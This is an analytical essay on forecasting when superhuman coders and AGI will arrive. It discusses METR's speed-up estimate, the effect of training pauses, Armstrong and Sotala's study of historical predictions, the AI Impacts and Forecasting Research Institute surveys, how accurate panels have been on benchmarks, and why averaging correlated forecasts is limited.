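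METR's study of Anthropic came closest to measuring that. METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the speed of progress to 1.8 times its earlier level. In Lifland's original model, half of progress comes from computing, whose pace doesn't change, so algorithmic research would have been going 2.6 times as fast as before.

With the bug corrected and his central values used for everything else, a company reaches that speed 64% of the way to a superhuman coder. The remaining 36% takes only eight months because progress keeps accelerating, so the coder arrives around June 2027. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up gives dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. This helps explain why METR's report could move forecasts so far.

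However, the result depends on how much a superhuman coder would speed up research, which nobody has observed. Lifland's central guess was 8.5 times, and the low end of his range was 2.5. If 2.5 were right, Anthropic's 2.6 would mean it already had a superhuman coder. The measurement would then mainly be evidence that a superhuman coder helps little, and much weaker evidence of how close the milestone is.

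Naam objects that spending and other inputs may explain much of the recent progress, and that AI improves more slowly on real research than on benchmarks. Both objections would push the date later. To settle this, evidence would have to follow the same kinds of real research over time and separate the effect of AI from that of extra computing power.

### What a pause does to the date

All these calculations assume that companies keep trying to make progress as fast as they can, which Lifland and Jurkovic stated as a condition of their forecast. The training pauses of 2026 changed one of the causes the dates depend on, and a forecast that excludes slowdowns gives no estimate of how likely another is or how long it would last.

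The forecasters' final medians did make some allowance. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added about a year to the model's date to allow for factors such as government intervention, setbacks at leading companies, and companies prioritising other goals. The extra year was again a judgement, made before any of the pauses.

If eight months of work remain and everyone stops for two months, the milestone arrives two months later. If companies instead halve the pace of all progress until the milestone arrives, the remaining work takes 16 months. A pause at one company may not change the date, because the forecast is for the first company to reach the milestone. If a pause covers only training, researchers can still use existing models to plan the next ones, so the delay may be shorter than the pause.

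Pauses also make the measured trend harder to interpret. On METR's chart, a postponed release looks like slower progress even when the company's internal models are still improving. A forecaster who refits the line will find a longer doubling time and may wrongly assume it still applies after training resumes.

Zvi expects that collective action would lengthen timelines, and he wants it to happen. The AI Futures Project wants it too, and has published several proposals for slowing the leading companies down. If those proposals succeed and no automated coder has arrived by the end of 2028, the forecast for the fastest feasible progress could still have been right. People could check it only if the authors said in advance how much delay they would attribute to a pause of a given length and scope.

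## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Lifland and Jurkovic used judgement to fill in the parts of their model that nobody had measured. Many forecasters name a date without using a model. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied such predictions made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

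### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the year given a 50% probability, the midpoint of a range, or the median expert's date from a group. If a prediction dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without correcting it, because the list had about as many predictions of one as of the other. He also had to interpret ambiguous phrases such as "during this century", which, written in 2000, could mean a range with a midpoint of 2050 or a deadline of 2100.

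The resulting dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. But many predictions clustered 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, including 21 of the 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). One explanation is that predicting a milestone about 20 years away makes a researcher's work look relevant, without the risk of being proved wrong during her current career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

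Forecasts can cluster around 20 years away without being biased. Someone who gives AI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will put the median 20 years away whenever they are asked. However, decades of failure are a reason to lower that yearly chance. Laplace's rule of succession, counting each year since 1956 as a failure, would have given a median wait of 57 years in 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from other people's, but their samples were small. The difference between 34% and 39% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points. They also compared how far ahead people placed AI, which, as they acknowledged, doesn't show who was more accurate. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, but all of them had failed, because nobody had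 built human-level AI by 2012. The database therefore contained no successful predictions, which might have shown a different pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of it.

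### When expert judgement works

Psychologists have found that expert judgement tends to be reliable when a task repeats, when experts can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone predicting when AGI will arrive may never find out, and has to judge a machine that nobody has built. According to Armstrong and Sotala, predicting AI dates clearly meets only one of the conditions for good judgement, which is that people expect some errors.

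Forecasters can improve their chances of being accurate by breaking the problem into parts or making interim predictions, as the AI Futures Project did. Armstrong and Sotala also recommended listening to experts who present a model, because simple formulas often outperform the experts whose criteria they use.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", meaning progress through hard work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well. Video game developers, for example, are often too optimistic about release dates, but seldom absurdly so. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof depends on insight. A forecaster who derives an AGI date from computing power treats AGI as grind, and has to show that AGI needs no new insight.

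In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26% said current methods might be enough, and 19% said they are enough.

Choosing which experts to trust is also hard. In the 2014 paper that scored Kurzweil's predictions, Armstrong and colleagues compared the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from outside the field. They thought the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, but Dreyfus turned out to be far closer to the truth. This single comparison shows that a good reputation in the field doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, though it can't show how often outsiders do better.

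### What the surveys ask

A survey at least puts the same question to everyone at the same time. In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

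Researchers gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. The wait until that date fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight years of the drop are the time that passed between the first and latest surveys, and the other 19 are due to researchers changing their minds.

AI Impacts also asked when machines will be able to do every occupation. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. That gap is about three times as large as the change in the task date over eight years of AI progress. Slow adoption can't easily explain the gap, because under the definitions given in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, an occupation counts as soon as machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can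 do every task should be able to do every occupation. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* questions whether respondents to the 2023 survey, which showed the same pattern, really expected such machines to exist for generations without taking over the work. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

The forecast date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a probability curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers give the milestone a 90%, a 30% and a 15% chance by 2042. The mean is 45%, which puts the date when the milestone reaches a 50% chance soon after 2042, but the median is 30%, which could put that date decades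 later.

The latest survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it drew on. Its answers were also 21 months old when published. The respondents had not seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that the AI 2027 forecasters used as the starting point for their trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures from its panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with very good records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human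 labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80%, to include the possibility that panelists don't agree before 2100, gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This puts even odds at about 2057 rather than 2050.

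| Survey | Milestone | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, October 2026 | A broad range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that its demanding kind of AGI exists | about 2057 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

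In the Cybernews poll, 22% of respondents said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, so the median answer was three to five years. The dates in the table differ partly because the definitions differ and partly because the surveys reached different people at different times. Only the two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey.

The institute's question also concerns what panelists will say, and the institute has misreported answers to this kind of question before. In an earlier survey, experts estimated what share of the panel would say that a "rapid" scenario best described AI in 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its report after a critic pointed out the mistake, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose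 "rapid" would also have answered 23%, while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects that respondents could choose only among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, so anyone who expected such robots later had no option that fitted. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that the median date on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. The Metaculus question adds conditions that the scenario lacks, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

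### Panel forecasts and what followed

Panels' AGI dates are rarely tested, but panels also make short-term forecasts. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

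| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results favour the experts, but by much less than the factor of about 65 that comes from multiplying the ratios. Multiplying them assumes the results are independent, and faster progress in language models could have produced all four.

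The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A forecaster who corrects for the panel's errors on AI therefore shouldn't assume that panels underestimate technology in general.

The institute's later panel made a similar error about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on its hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The error looks smaller when counted in problems rather than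 years. According to a note below the article, there were 15 problems in the hardest group, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam gives four hours for the same model. By METR's estimate, about four-fifths of the rise expected for 2026 had happened with more than seven months of the year left.

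Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.2 doublings. The experts' forecast implies one doubling every seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. They seem to have extended that trend even though more recent data already pointed to a faster one. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert forecast was 2030, which would require each doubling to take at least 18 months. The two medians may belong to different people, but as a group the experts expected progress on this measure to slow sharply.

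Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders expected progress too soon, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but he counts his own forecasts for the end of 2026 among the underestimates.

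### Do these errors discredit the late dates?

Whether a forecaster should change a date when benchmark scores rise faster than expected depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. Suppose that in 2026 two panelists both forecast AGI in 2050. One thinks high benchmark scores will lead to AGI but expects them to rise slowly. If they rise twice as fast as she assumed, her wait falls from 24 years to 12 and her date becomes 2038. The other thinks benchmarks leave out most of what AGI requires, so he can be just as wrong about the scores and keep his date.

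Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But it also notes that a person can hold a late date because she doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards the milestone, and it cites this doubt as a crucial difference between Lifland's early date and Erdil's later one.

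The median expert on the institute's panel expected progress to slow even on METR's benchmark, and that expectation may well be part of the reason for the 2050 date. This is a good reason to move the date earlier, but the surveys don't show by how much, because respondents only had to give a date, not the steps that lead to it.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between panelists' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term existential risk. Those questions were about risks, not the date of AGI, but the result gives little reason to expect that accuracy over three years will identify whose long-range views to trust.

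### What averaging can repair

If one forecaster is too optimistic and another too pessimistic, their errors partly cancel in the average. In the tournament, the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. The institute notes that many questions suited such simple rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

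Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, then

variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where n is the number of forecasters. Suppose each is typically wrong by ten years. With independent errors, averaging 1,580 answers would bring the typical error down to three months. If the correlation is 0.5, ten forecasters bring it down to 7.4 years, and 1,580 bring it down only to 7.1. Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI dates. But researchers read the same papers, watch the same models improve and hear about one another's forecasts, so it could easily be high.

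Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about human extinction or similar disempowerment. Their estimate matched the median researcher's answer in the December 2024 survey. Kauk warns that the models' judgements are not independent, because they probably echo training data that includes published expert polls. Their agreement with the polls therefore adds little evidence.

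AI systems built for forecasting now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but nobody yet knows how far that skill carries over to other kinds of question. It is especially hard to check for the date of AGI because nobody has received any feedback on predictions of it, a problem Armstrong and Sotala raised about human experts.

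An average can also hide disagreement. If half of a panel expects AGI around 2030 because they trust the benchmarks, and the other half expects it around 2070 because they don't, the mean is 2050, a year that nobody on the panel thinks likely. A planner would learn more from the two dates and the reasons for them.
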